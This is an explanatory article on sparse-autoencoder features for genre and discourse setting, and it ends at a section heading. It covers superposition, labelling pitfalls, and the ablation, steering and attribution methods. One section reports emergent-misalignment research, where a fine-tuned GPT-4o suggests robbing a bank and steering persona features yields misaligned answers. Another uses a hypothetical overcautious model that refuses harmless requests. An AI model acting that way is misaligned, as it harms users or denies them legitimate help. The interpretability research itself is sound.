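# Sparse-autoencoder features for document genre and discourse setting

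## What these features are and what is asked of them

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts, called features, that a person can name. One feature may respond to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge and little else. Others stay active across whole pages because of the kind of document the model is processing, such as a short story, a contract, a research abstract, or a chat with an assistant.

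People hold novelists and doctors to different rules about false statements, and a language model trained on the writing of both usually produces text that follows the appropriate rules. Document-level features might contribute to this behavior, or they might only track the kind of text in the input.

### Tokens, activations and crowded neurons

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a long list of numbers called an activation vector. Each layer computes an update from this vector and the vectors of earlier tokens, then adds the update to the vector. The running total is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into probabilities for the next token. Because the updates draw on earlier tokens, even the vector for a word with little meaning of its own, such as "the", can contain a good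 deal of information about the document around it.

A single neuron, one unit inside a layer, is mostly a poor guide to genre, such as whether a text is a contract. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Three of those four are kinds of writing or talk, so the neuron's activity alone doesn't identify the genre. Researchers call neurons that respond to such unrelated inputs polysemantic.

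The usual explanation is superposition, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues demonstrated in very small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). A space with n dimensions has room for only n directions at exact right angles to each other, but the number of directions at nearly right angles grows exponentially with n. A network can therefore store more features than it has dimensions, but with some interference, because one active feature makes others appear faintly active. There is little interference when few features are active at once. In one experiment, a toy network had two dimensions for five features. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it stored all five, in a pentagon.

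*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which red, green and blue are three arrows of equal length on a plane, 120 degrees apart. A dark red (one third red, no green or blue) lands on the same point as a salmon pink (full red, two thirds green, two thirds blue). But if no colour may mix more than two of the three, each point represents only one colour. The paper's theorems extend the idea to n on-or-off features in d dimensions. If the features' directions are suitably spread out, a simple network can recover which features are active with high probability, as long as the expected number of active ones is at most of the order of d/log n.

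*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, concludes that rare features are natural candidates for superposition, while frequent ones may need cleaner directions. Genre features don't fit neatly into either group. A feature for legal text is off in most documents, but inside a contract it may be on at nearly every token, alongside features for whatever else the contract mentions.

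Superposition may not be the only cause of polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated features. Bricken and colleagues tried to eliminate superposition by forcing their networks' activity to be very sparse, but still got polysemantic neurons. They explain this with an example in which a single on-or-off neuron is available to distinguish four mutually exclusive, equally common features, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for two, the loss is ln 2, about 0.69, so training favours a polysemantic neuron.

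### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE leaves the model as it is and looks for the hidden directions afterwards. The version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet has two layers. The encoder takes an activation vector **x** and computes a strength for each of F features:

$$f_i = \max(0,\; \mathbf{e}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + a_i)$$

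Here **e**ᵢ is the feature's row of encoder weights and aᵢ is its bias. Taking the larger of zero and the result, an operation called ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the vector by adding up the feature directions **d**ᵢ in proportion to their strengths, plus a bias **c** of its own:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = f_1\mathbf{d}_1 + f_2\mathbf{d}_2 + \dots + f_F\mathbf{d}_F + \mathbf{c}$$

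Training adjusts all the weights and biases to make the following loss small on average:

$$\text{loss} = \|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda\,\big(f_1\|\mathbf{d}_1\| + \dots + f_F\|\mathbf{d}_F\|\big)$$

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The other is the sparsity penalty, which increases with feature activity and is weighted by λ. The penalty includes the length of each feature's direction because training could otherwise lower the penalty just by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions to match.

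An invented example with two dimensions and four features shows how the parts work together. The activation vector is (3, −2), perhaps from a passage in a court judgment that quotes a witness. Each feature's encoder row equals its direction, each encoder bias is −0.1, and the decoder bias is zero.

| Feature | Direction | Before ReLU | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal prose | (1, 0) | 2.9 | 2.9 |
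| Recipes | (−1, 0) | −3.1 | 0 |
| Source code | (0, 1) | −2.1 | 0 |
| Quoted speech | (0, −1) | 1.9 | 1.9 |

Two features are active, and the decoder returns 2.9 × (1, 0) + 1.9 × (0, −1) = (2.9, −1.9). The reconstruction error is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. With λ at 0.2, the penalty is 0.2 × 4.8 = 0.96, so the total loss is 0.98. A perfect copy would need strengths of 3 and 2 and would have a total loss of 1.00, so training leads to a slightly shrunken copy. If a passage contained equal amounts of source code and quoted speech, the SAE in this example would detect neither, because their directions would cancel.

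Templeton and colleagues trained three sparse-autoencoder dictionaries on the residual stream at the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active at any token. The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained, and about 65% of the features in the largest dictionary never fired on a sample of ten million tokens. Failing to find a feature for affidavits in such a dictionary is therefore weak evidence that the model has no representation of them.

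Finding a clean dictionary of features does not settle what the model is made of. Bricken and colleagues are agnostic about whether networks are in some basic sense composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

Training produces a feature as a direction and a pattern of strengths, without a name. A person or another language model gives it a name, called the feature label, most often by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) calls this an input-based explanation. An output-based explanation instead uses the words whose probability the feature's direction would raise. The two can disagree. Templeton and colleagues also found that their features matched their input-based labels less well as activation weakened. They had trouble measuring how reliably a feature fires on all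 the text that fits its label; a feature labelled "legal text", for example, may fire on only some legal text.

The most important features here are context features, which stay active over long stretches of text because of the kind of document it is. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found many of them in OpenAI's GPT-4o and noticed that the tokens that activated them had no obvious relation to the concept they represented. Unlike a feature for a bridge, which activates on the bridge's name, a context feature may activate on a comma.

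### Genre, register, setting and topic

A novel may narrate a murder, a court judgment may set out the evidence and apply the law to it, and a chat user may ask an assistant how to commit one. The three texts share a topic, which is what their words are about, but differ in almost every other way.

Document genre is the kind of text a passage belongs to. Lee (2001), in *Genres, Registers, Text Types, Domains, and Styles*, treats genres as categories that a culture recognises by external criteria such as purpose and intended audience. Register is the language associated with a situation. Lee describes a single legal register that appears in several genres, including wills, affidavits and courtroom debates. He denies that there is a literary register, because imaginative writing depends on idiosyncrasy. If that is right, a feature for fiction has less uniform wording to respond to than a feature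 for legal text.

The terms "genre" and "register" have no settled usage. Biber and Conrad, in *Register, Genre, and Style*, reserve "genre" for the conventional structure of a complete text, such as the way a letter opens and closes. They find that registers differ mostly in how often linguistic features occur. Conversation, for example, has more pronouns and fewer nouns than news reports. Machine-learning researchers often treat the two words as synonyms, as *Register Always Matters* (2025) does in a study of training data.

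Discourse setting is the situation in which people, or a person and a machine, communicate, such as a chat with an assistant, a question-and-answer page, or a staged test. The murder request belongs to a setting more than to a genre, because one party asks, the other answers, and the asker may act on the answer. A setting can also contain a genre. If the user asks the assistant for a chapter of a crime novel, the setting is still a chat but the genre is fiction, and the rules of the two may conflict.

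Topic is the easiest of these to mistake for genre. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) sorted web pages into 24 topics and, separately, into 24 formats, where format covers style, intent and venue. The two sortings were nearly independent, with a normalised mutual information of about 0.10, where 0 means no relation. Unsupervised clusters of the pages followed topic (0.46) much more than format (0.13). The clustering used embeddings from a separate small model, so the result does not carry over directly to SAEs, but it is a reason to be suspicious of feature labels. A feature that fires on court judgments may be tracking law as a subject, in which case it should also fire on a newspaper story about a trial but not on a catering contract.

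### When the same sentence is proper and improper

Biber and Conrad point out that "ok, see ya later" is an unremarkable way to end a conversation but an almost inconceivable way to end a textbook. Expectations differ between the two settings, and communities enforce them. Lee, following the linguist John Swales, describes genres as owned and to some extent policed by the groups that use them.

Norm-relevant behaviour is output that counts as proper or improper depending on genre or setting. "The bridge collapsed in 1911 and forty people drowned" is fine in a novel even if no such bridge existed, but in an encyclopedia article it would be a fabrication. Friends can tell each other that "Most patients recover within a week" without giving a source, while a reviewer of a medical paper would ask for a citation. When a character in a thriller assures another that diving needs no training, readers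 learn something about the character. The same line is dangerous advice when an assistant gives it to a user who has asked whether to go diving, and step-by-step instructions for a weapon are worse. Code that is open to attack is appropriate as an example in a security textbook but not in software for a customer.

A model needs more than a general tendency towards truth or caution to handle these cases well, because it has to produce the false sentence in one context and not in another. Something inside the model must represent the difference between those contexts, and features that track genre and setting are natural candidates.

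### Label, driver or gate

A feature that fires on legal text may be an input label, a driver or a gate. An input label tracks the genre but has no effect on the behaviour being studied. A driver raises or lowers that behaviour regardless of what else is in the prompt; for example, it might make every output more hedged. A gate changes how strongly some other part of the prompt affects the output, so an unsupported claim might cause hedging in a legal brief but not in a story.

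In a hypothetical example, a model refuses 80 of 100 dangerous requests and, being overcautious, 30 of 100 harmless ones. An experimenter then turns up a fiction feature. If the refusals stay at 80 and 30, the feature is a label with respect to refusal. If they fall to 60 and 10, it is a driver, because both rates dropped by the same amount. If they go to 40 and 30, it is a gate, because the model has become less responsive to danger but treats harmless requests as before. An experiment with only dangerous requests could not distinguish the driver from the gate, because refusals would drop in both cases.

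The same feature can be a label for one behaviour and a driver for another, so any question about its role has to name the behaviour. Knowing what a feature represents does not settle its role. Templeton and colleagues warn against reading much into the mere existence of a feature for deception, since knowing about lies is different from lying. They require that a feature's concept is reliably present in the text when it fires, and that changing the feature's strength changes the output in a relevant way. These requirements cover labels and drivers but not gates, because a feature can meet both without anyone having checked whether its effect depends on the rest of the prompt. Wang and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their own work, saying that understanding how such features interact with each other and with the model's inputs may take deeper investigation.

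### Emergent misalignment

Much of the causal evidence comes from experiments on emergent misalignment, the broad malicious behaviour that can appear after researchers fine-tune a model (train it further) on bad answers in one narrow domain. For example, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect car-maintenance advice. When a user asked the model for quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) add two conditions to the definition: both the prompt and the bad content must lie outside the training domain, and the change must be more than a loss of competence.

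The phenomenon matters for genre because many of the ten features that Wang and colleagues found to control the misbehaviour most strongly appeared to be context features. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, report similar control in open-weight models, which anyone can download. Steering single features, by changing their strength from outside, produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in models that had been behaving well. Both groups favour the explanation that fine-tuning strengthens a villainous character the model learned from its original training text. Domingues and colleagues count this as one of several explanations still under consideration. Another is that the model generalises from the intent or context that the bad answers imply, and a third is based on the training process itself. These explanations are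 hard to test against each other because each so far rests on a different mix of models and data.

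## Which genre and setting features have been reported, and how they are labelled

A dictionary learns its features from the text its makers run through the model, so the choice of text affects which genre features researchers can report. In the discussion under *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, an online critique of the Claude 3 Sonnet work, one researcher describes training a dictionary on chess data alone, and every feature in it was about chess. The dictionaries behind the published genre features were trained on less specialized text, but that text differs enough between dictionaries that it's worth knowing what each one used.

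### The dictionaries

Anthropic published its paper on the three Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries in May 2024 and posted it to a preprint server in May 2026, so citations with either date refer to the same dictionaries. Templeton and colleagues chose the middle layer because they expected to find abstract features there. Sonnet was a finished commercial chat model, but the text used to train the dictionaries contained no conversations in the Human/Assistant format. Any chat feature in these dictionaries must therefore have come from other kinds of dialogue. Such a feature can still fire in real chats, just as some features respond to pictures of the concepts they represent even though the training data contained no images.

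OpenAI's dictionary for GPT-4o has about 2.1 million features, also from the middle layer. Wang and colleagues trained it on part of the model's pretraining data, the text a model learns from before it is trained as an assistant. They expected the representations that matter for generalisation to form during pretraining. They then applied the dictionary to the finished chat model.

Most of the readable labels for legal and academic text come from a smaller dictionary, which the company Goodfire trained on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B using a million chats. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) feed Llama documents from any source and record the highest activation of each feature in each document. They then use the labels to search, sort and compare the documents. The dictionary has 65,536 features but only 61,521 labels, perhaps because Goodfire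 removed many features it considered harmful. The lack of a label for a disreputable genre is therefore weak evidence that Llama has no feature for it.

Several open releases cover more layers. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) provides dictionaries for every layer of seven of Alibaba's Qwen models, and *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does the same for chat versions of smaller Qwen models. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) covers every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters. According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, each dictionary for a pretrained model has a counterpart adapted to the chat version, which should make it easier to see what chat training changes.

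| Model | Features per dictionary | Layers | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | about 1, 4 and 34 million | middle | general text, no Human/Assistant chats |
| GPT-4o | about 2.1 million | middle | part of the pretraining data |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65,536 | layer 50 | a million chats |
| Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, 1.7 to 35 billion parameters | about 32,000 to 128,000 | all | Alibaba's own pretraining data |
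| Qwen3 chat models, 1.7 to 8 billion parameters | about 16,000 or 65,000 (smallest model) | all for the two smaller models, the first nine for the largest | educational web pages |

A dictionary's feature count is a poor guide to how much it covers. Most features in Sonnet's largest dictionary never fired in testing, while the Qwen Team reports a negligible number of dead features in almost all of its dictionaries.

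### Features that stay on

Context neurons were a precursor to context features. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee et al., 2023) searched for context neurons with sparse probing, which trains a simple classifier restricted to a few neurons. A context feature has a similar function but is a direction in activation space, so it need not align with any neuron.

*Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measures a feature's persistence as the probability that it fires in both of two neighbouring passages from the same document, minus the probability that it fires in both of two passages of the same lengths from different documents. A contract feature that fires throughout one document in ten and nowhere else would fire in both neighbouring passages 10% of the time and in both unrelated passages 1% of the time, so it would score 0.09. A feature for a common word that appears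 at random in a tenth of all passages would score zero (1% minus 1%), as would a feature that is always on.

A feature's persistence doesn't show what it represents. The tokens where it fires may not show this either, because the model can store information about a whole document at a full stop. Jiang and colleagues mention a feature, found by Kantamneni and colleagues in 2025, that separated human from AI-written text in one dataset and fired mostly on full stops and other punctuation. It could be a context feature that happens to fire on punctuation, or it could be a detector of punctuation habits, which would fail on a dataset with different habits. Jiang and colleagues suspect something like the latter. One way to test this would be to change only the punctuation in each text.

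### The reported features

The table below lists examples by genre and setting. The labels in quotation marks are the published ones.

| Genre or setting | Feature | Model | Source | Intervention in the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiction | Classical Chinese style | Qwen3 | *Qwen-Scope* | Steering, one example |
| Fiction | "Will they/won't they writing tropes" | Llama 3.3 70B | Jiang and colleagues | None |
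| Legal | "Legal boilerplate for limiting liability and damages in contracts" | Llama 3.3 70B | Jiang and colleagues | None |
| Academic | "Academic writing describing novel methods and their advantages" | Llama 3.3 70B | Jiang and colleagues | None |
| Question and answer | "Question-and-answer sequences in dialogue" | Llama 3.3 70B | Jiang and colleagues | None |
| Code | Errors in code | Claude 3 Sonnet | Templeton and colleagues | Ablation |
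| Chat | "The assistant should maintain character voice and narrative flow in role-play" | Llama 3.3 70B | Jiang and colleagues | None |
| Chat | Refusal | Qwen3 chat models | He and colleagues | Steering |

The evidence is weakest for the legal and academic rows. Both labels come from a dictionary trained on chats. Jiang and colleagues used the features to find documents, so they had no reason to test how changing Llama's activations affects its output. They reported these labels because the features suited particular search queries, so the labels don't show how many legal features Llama has.

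The evidence for fiction is better but patchy. When the Qwen Team asked a model to continue a story in modern Chinese and activated the classical-Chinese feature, the model wrote in a classical literary style. This changed the register within fiction, so it doesn't show that the feature can turn fiction on or off. *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (2026) searches a dictionary of 82,944 features for those that accompany recurring writing behaviours in generated books. It checks the candidates with attribution (a gradient-based estimate of a feature's contribution to the output) and with interventions, and calls the analysis exploratory.

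The refusal features in the chat row are a borderline case because they may represent the act of refusing rather than the chat setting. Steering GPT-4o's "toxic persona" feature changes how misaligned the model's answers are, but this feature is also borderline because a persona can appear in several genres.

### How a feature gets its name

Sixty thousand features are too many for people to label by hand, so a language model usually does it. The procedure of Jiang and colleagues is typical:

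1. Collect ten texts in which the feature fires and ten in which it doesn't.
2. Put brackets around every token where the feature is active.
3. Ask a language model for the most specific property that the first ten texts share and the other ten lack.
4. Test the description on other texts.

The instructions for the third step tell the model to read the words before the brackets as well as the bracketed tokens, which is essential for labelling a context feature. If a feature for contracts activates on commas, a labeller that looked only at the bracketed tokens might label it "commas".

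Projects differ in how they choose example texts for a feature. Jiang and colleagues sample at random from the texts where the feature fires, while the Qwen Team describes the more common practice of using contexts with strong activation. Templeton and colleagues illustrate their features with examples from the top 20 texts. For each of four features, they also had Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, rate how well about a thousand activations matched the proposed description.

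Scoring works by prediction. Wang, Yang and colleagues give a judge model the description along with four passages where the feature fires and four where it is silent. They then combine the share of active passages that the judge matches, $r^+$, with the share of silent ones that it rejects, $r^-$:

$$I = \frac{2\,r^+ r^-}{r^+ + r^-}$$

If the judge matches three of the four active passages but rejects only two of the four silent ones, the score is 2 × 0.75 × 0.5 / 1.25 = 0.6. With a vague description such as "text in English", the judge might match every active passage, but if the silent passages are also in English, it would reject none of them and the score would be zero.

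A high score means that the description fits the pattern of activity, not that the model learned a concept and uses it. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, cites a conference paper from the same year, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, whose title states its finding. If a network with random weights can yield features that score just as well, the score must partly reflect regularities in the text.

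### What a "legal" feature may be tracking

The labeller names whatever the ten texts have in common, and legal texts share a subject, a formal vocabulary, a layout, and often a source. Jiang and colleagues publish a table showing how closely such properties are associated, with pairs such as "Legal or court-related document" and "Formal, structured language typical of legal texts". A language model proposed these pairs after reading batches of documents from the Pile, a large mixed collection of training text, as a baseline for comparison with the SAE. Another pass with a language model then checked which documents had each property, so the figures describe documents and not SAE features, although the entries look like feature labels.

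The table's main number is normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI). For properties i and j,

$$\text{NPMI}(i,j) = \frac{\ln\dfrac{P(i,j)}{P(i)\,P(j)}}{-\ln P(i,j)}$$

where P(i, j) is the share of documents with both. It is 0 if the properties are unrelated and 1 if they only ever occur together. The table also gives the share of documents with one property that have the other, in each direction, and the larger of those two shares, called conditional occurrence.

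Suppose that out of 1,000 documents, 40 are legal, 50 use formal legal language, and 35 have both properties. If the properties were independent, we would expect two documents to have both, so the actual overlap is 17.5 times as large. The NPMI is ln 17.5 / −ln 0.035, or about 0.85. The conditional occurrence is 35/40, or 0.875.

The real figures are similar:

| Kind of document | Property | NPMI | Documents of this kind that have the property | Documents with the property that are of this kind |
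|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal or court-related | Formal legal language | 0.88 | 85% | 64% |
| Legal documents or case summaries | Names of courts, jurisdictions or cases | 0.90 | 60% | 95% |
| Research papers or abstracts | Specialised scientific terms | 0.94 | 88% | 96% |

A hypothetical feature that fires only on the names of courts and cases could be mislabelled "legal documents". About 95% of the documents where it fires are legal, so if a labeller sees ten of them, the chance that all ten are legal is 0.947 to the tenth power, or about 58%. The label would then seem reasonable, even though the feature would not fire in 40% of legal documents. The ten texts the labeller sees where the feature does not fire are unlikely to reveal the mistake, because a random sample of the Pile contains few legal documents of any kind. To find it, the labeller would need contracts that cite no cases and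 news stories that mention them.

Jiang and colleagues found that data source was a confound in SAE features. In the Pile, question-and-answer features tended to fire in the same documents as software features, and biographical features in the same documents as category features. They traced the first pattern to StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and the second to Wikipedia articles with their category listings still attached. A feature labelled "biography" on such data might partly detect Wikipedia text.

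Grouping texts by their features can also sort them mainly by layout and wording. When Jiang and colleagues grouped film descriptions by all their features, the groups mostly reflected how each description began, and one consisted of plot summaries starting with "A" or "An". Grouping the same descriptions with an ordinary text embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, sorted them by subjects such as war and crime.

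A label can also reflect the setting of its training text. Jiang and colleagues searched the Pile for texts that contain a programming question. The top feature for the search was labelled "The user is asking for mathematical or programming explanations", and the search had an average precision of 0.20, against 0.76 for ordinary embeddings. (Average precision is 1 when every relevant document comes before every irrelevant one.) Perhaps these features respond only to text with a user and an assistant, and a question on a web forum isn't enough. A search for question-and-answer format did better, at 0.95 against 0.51 for the embeddings. Each search combines several features, so neither result tests one label on its own.

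There is some evidence that the labels can separate style from topic. Jiang and colleagues had a language model write 960 news paragraphs in which topic, sentiment, time frame and writing style (factual or narrative) varied independently. When they kept only the features whose labels concerned style, the paragraphs grouped by style, while ordinary embeddings still grouped them by topic. Varying style independently of topic is the right way to test a genre label, but it makes the test easy, because real narrative and reporting also differ in subject and source.

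### Weak activations

*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* argues that a label can fit a feature's strongest activations but not most of the others. At high activation, Sonnet's Golden Gate Bridge feature clearly concerns the bridge, but Anthropic's automated rating for the median text that activates it was "irrelevant". The critic estimates from a graph that the label fits fewer than 10% of the feature's activations, and compares it to calling water "the drowning liquid". The critic worries that someone might shut a system down whenever a "code error" feature fires, even though the feature also fires on many things that aren't code errors.

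Templeton and colleagues found that labels fit worse at weak activations, but this didn't trouble them much, because the largest activations affect the model's behaviour most and very weak ones may mean little. That reasoning works well for a feature that activates strongly on the name of a bridge, but less well for context features. A context feature matters because of what it does at its usual level in ordinary contracts or stories, and the 20 documents that activate it most in a huge collection may not be ordinary.

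The same critic checked whether a larger dictionary finds the same features as a smaller one. Anthropic listed 22 safety-related features for the smallest Sonnet dictionary, and the critic found related features for only 7 of them in the list for the largest. A commenter pointed out that the lists weren't meant to be exhaustive, so the true overlap is probably higher. The critic did not make this comparison for genre features.

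To account for weak activations when labelling features, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, divide documents into bins by how strongly a feature fires, including a bin where it doesn't fire, and show the labeller examples from across the range. They test a description by asking a model to guess the bin of each of 50 documents, then computing the rank correlation between the guessed and true bins. A label that fits only the strongest examples should score poorly.

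They want to detect AI-written text, so an input label is enough as long as the feature fires more on one kind of text than the other. They train a simple classifier on the features, and a person can see which described features led to a decision. On unfamiliar test data, the best version using only well-described features caught 89% of AI texts at a false-positive rate of 5%. A conventional detector they made by fine-tuning the small model Gemma 2 2B caught 53%.

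Features that the labelling model describes poorly can still help tell human from machine writing. With dictionaries not adapted to the task, dropping these features cut the detection rate on the same data from 82% to 61%.

### Labelling whole passages

If labels for context features suffer because the SAE works on one token at a time, training it on longer stretches of text might help. Wang, Yang and colleagues did this with a nine-billion-parameter Qwen model and a billion tokens from the Pile. They averaged the model's activations over chunks of 32 to 512 tokens and trained three kinds of SAE on the averages. Mean-Chunk reconstructs the average it receives. Cross-Chunk predicts the average of a neighbouring chunk in the same document, which the model processed separately. Joint-Chunk does both.

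The researchers then drew 1,000 features at random from each dictionary. They counted a feature as high-level if at least six of ten strong examples, all from different documents, shared a stable concept that no surface rule, such as a fixed phrase, could explain. In the Mean-Chunk dictionary, 34.8% of the sampled features passed, compared with 17.2% in a standard token-level dictionary. Cross-Chunk features were the most persistent across neighbouring passages. When the researchers removed the words that signal backtracking from passages where a model backtracks in its reasoning, Mean-Chunk still detected 66% of the passages, while the token-level dictionaries detected fewer than 5%.

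These large gains make chunk-level dictionaries a promising place to look for genre features. But neighbouring passages of a court judgment share a topic and a source as well as a genre, and Cross-Chunk training rewards a feature for capturing any of the three. Wang, Yang and colleagues expect shared topics to help with the prediction. The passages they use to illustrate the features (programming, medicine, news and mathematics) differ in both subject and form, so they don't show which of the two the features track. A better test would compare a medical abstract with a medical thriller, which share a subject but differ in form.

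### Are these features just themes?

Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*, argue that this tendency to capture themes is built into the method. A topic model treats each document as a mixture of themes and tries to recover the themes and their proportions. The classic version, Latent Dirichlet Allocation, treats a document as if its writer chose each word by picking a theme according to the document's proportions and then picking a word typical of that theme.

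Girrbach and Akata replace words with small pushes in activation space. Each push belongs to one theme, points in that theme's direction, and has a random strength. When there are very many small pushes, the document's vector **D** becomes

$$\mathbf{D} = s\,W\boldsymbol{\theta} + \text{noise}$$

where the columns of W are the theme directions, **θ** holds the proportions, and s is the total strength. Now write **a** = s**θ** for the strength of each theme. Assume that all proportions are equally likely beforehand, and that large total strengths are exponentially less likely than small ones, at a rate β. With noise of variance σ², the most probable explanation of **D** is the one that minimises

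$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\|\mathbf{D}-W\mathbf{a}\|^2 + \beta\,(a_1 + \dots + a_K)$$

with no strength below zero. Multiplying by 2σ² gives the SAE loss for directions of length one, with a sparsity weight of λ = 2σ²β. An SAE trained with that loss is therefore looking for the most probable mixture of themes.

The derivation assumes one vector per document, whereas most dictionaries work token by token. The difference is small for context features, which are roughly constant across a document. A "theme" in this sense could also be a genre, since the mathematics doesn't restrict it to subject matter.

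However, the naming step leans towards subject matter. Girrbach and Akata describe each feature by the words associated with it. To keep the descriptions informative, they assign part of every document to a background of common words and give more weight to rare ones. Pronouns and other common words help distinguish conversation from news reports, so this method would tend to name a genre feature after the subjects it most often appears with.

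Girrbach and Akata conclude that a feature is a thematic component whose activation combines with others to account for a vector, so nobody should expect it to control behaviour by itself. They cite published failures of SAE steering. If they are right, most genre features should turn out to label the input.

But steering has worked with GPT-4o's toxic persona and the classical-Chinese feature, so the rule has exceptions. The derivation allows for them, because the loss measures only how well the features rebuild an activation and not what the model's later layers do with it. A theme may or may not affect the output, and we can't expect steering to work just because training found the feature. Experiments on the model are needed to find out whether a particular genre feature controls anything.

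## How to test whether a feature labels, drives or gates behaviour

To find out what a feature does, researchers remove it or turn it up inside the model and compare the outputs. They can also use gradients to estimate the effect of removing it. Any of these methods can show that a feature has some effect, but to show that it is a gate, researchers also have to vary the rest of the prompt.

### Ablation, steering and clamping

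An SAE rebuilds an activation vector imperfectly, so the original vector is **x** = **x̂** + **ε**, where **ε** is the reconstruction error. Templeton and colleagues set one feature in the reconstruction to a chosen value v and leave the error as it was. A feature contributes its strength times its direction, so the new vector is

$$\mathbf{x}' = \hat{\mathbf{x}} + (v - f_i)\,\mathbf{d}_i + \boldsymbol{\varepsilon} = \mathbf{x} + (v - f_i)\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

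They call this clamping. Zero ablation is clamping with v = 0, and mean ablation is clamping with v equal to the feature's average strength over some collection of texts. Another way to steer is to add a fixed multiple of the feature's direction, whatever its current strength:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \alpha\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

In the invented example of a court judgment with activation vector (3, −2), the legal-prose feature had direction (1, 0) and strength 2.9. If its average strength over all texts is 0.2, the interventions have these results:

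| Intervention | Setting | New vector |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | v = 0 | (0.1, −2) |
| Mean ablation | v = 0.2 | (0.3, −2) |
| Clamping | v = 10 | (10.1, −2) |
| Adding the direction | α = 10 | (13, −2) |

Clamping sets the feature to the same value in every document, while adding the direction shifts the activations by the same amount in every document. This matters when an experiment compares genres, because clamping a fiction feature changes a story less than it changes a report.

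Dropping the error term removes everything the SAE failed to capture, which might change the output by itself. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem differently when they measure single features. They run the model once with the full reconstruction and once with the feature removed from it, so the error term is missing from both runs.

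Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, slightly prefer mean ablation to zero ablation, because an activation of zero has no special meaning in most parts of a model. This is less of a concern for SAE features, where zero means the feature is off. With mean ablation, the choice of texts to average over matters. Replacing a fiction feature's activation with its average over fiction would leave it almost unchanged in a typical story, so a test of genre needs the average over some other genre.

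The experimenter also has to choose where to intervene. Templeton and colleagues ablate a feature at one token position but steer it at every position. Ablating at one position suits a feature that fires on a name. A context feature may be active at hundreds of earlier tokens, and later layers can still read it from those positions, so ablating it at a single token will probably understate its effect.

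The experimenter also has to choose how strongly to clamp the feature. Templeton and colleagues typically had to clamp features beyond the range they reach in real text to get interesting results. They mostly used values between −10 and 10 times a feature's maximum, and found that values around 100 times the maximum usually reduced the output to nonsense, such as one token repeated indefinitely.

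### Attribution

Ablation requires a separate run of the model for each feature, which is too slow for a dictionary of two million. Attribution estimates all the effects from a single gradient. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, start with a completion that the model has produced and its log-loss L, which is higher when the completion is less likely. They ignore the encoder and measure a feature's strength as the projection **x** · **d**ᵢ. Mean ablation would replace this with the projection of the average activation, **x̄** · **d**ᵢ. If **g** is the gradient of L with respect to **x**, the loss would change by about

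$$\Delta L \approx -(\mathbf{g}\cdot\mathbf{d}_i)\,\big((\mathbf{x}-\bar{\mathbf{x}})\cdot\mathbf{d}_i\big)$$

Suppose the projection is 3, its average is 1, and the gradient along the feature's direction is −0.5. The estimated change is 0.5 × 2 = 1, so removing the feature would make the completion about 2.7 times less likely. Templeton and colleagues use the same idea with a baseline of zero and measure the effect on the difference between the scores of two possible next tokens.

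This first-order estimate is accurate only if the gradient stays roughly constant between the feature's actual value and the baseline. If a feature pushes a model so far towards refusing that it refuses almost every time, a slightly weaker push would make hardly any difference. The gradient is then near zero and so is the attribution, even if removing the feature would end the refusals. Integrated gradients reduces this error by averaging the gradient at several points between the baseline and the actual value, but it takes more computation.

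Dupre la Tour and Mossing distinguish attribution from the gradient alone. A feature that is inactive in the prompt can have a large gradient because turning it on would have a strong effect. Attribution also requires the feature's activation to differ from its average, so it identifies features that contributed to the particular completion. They therefore recommend computing attribution on text the model itself wrote.

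### Necessity and sufficiency

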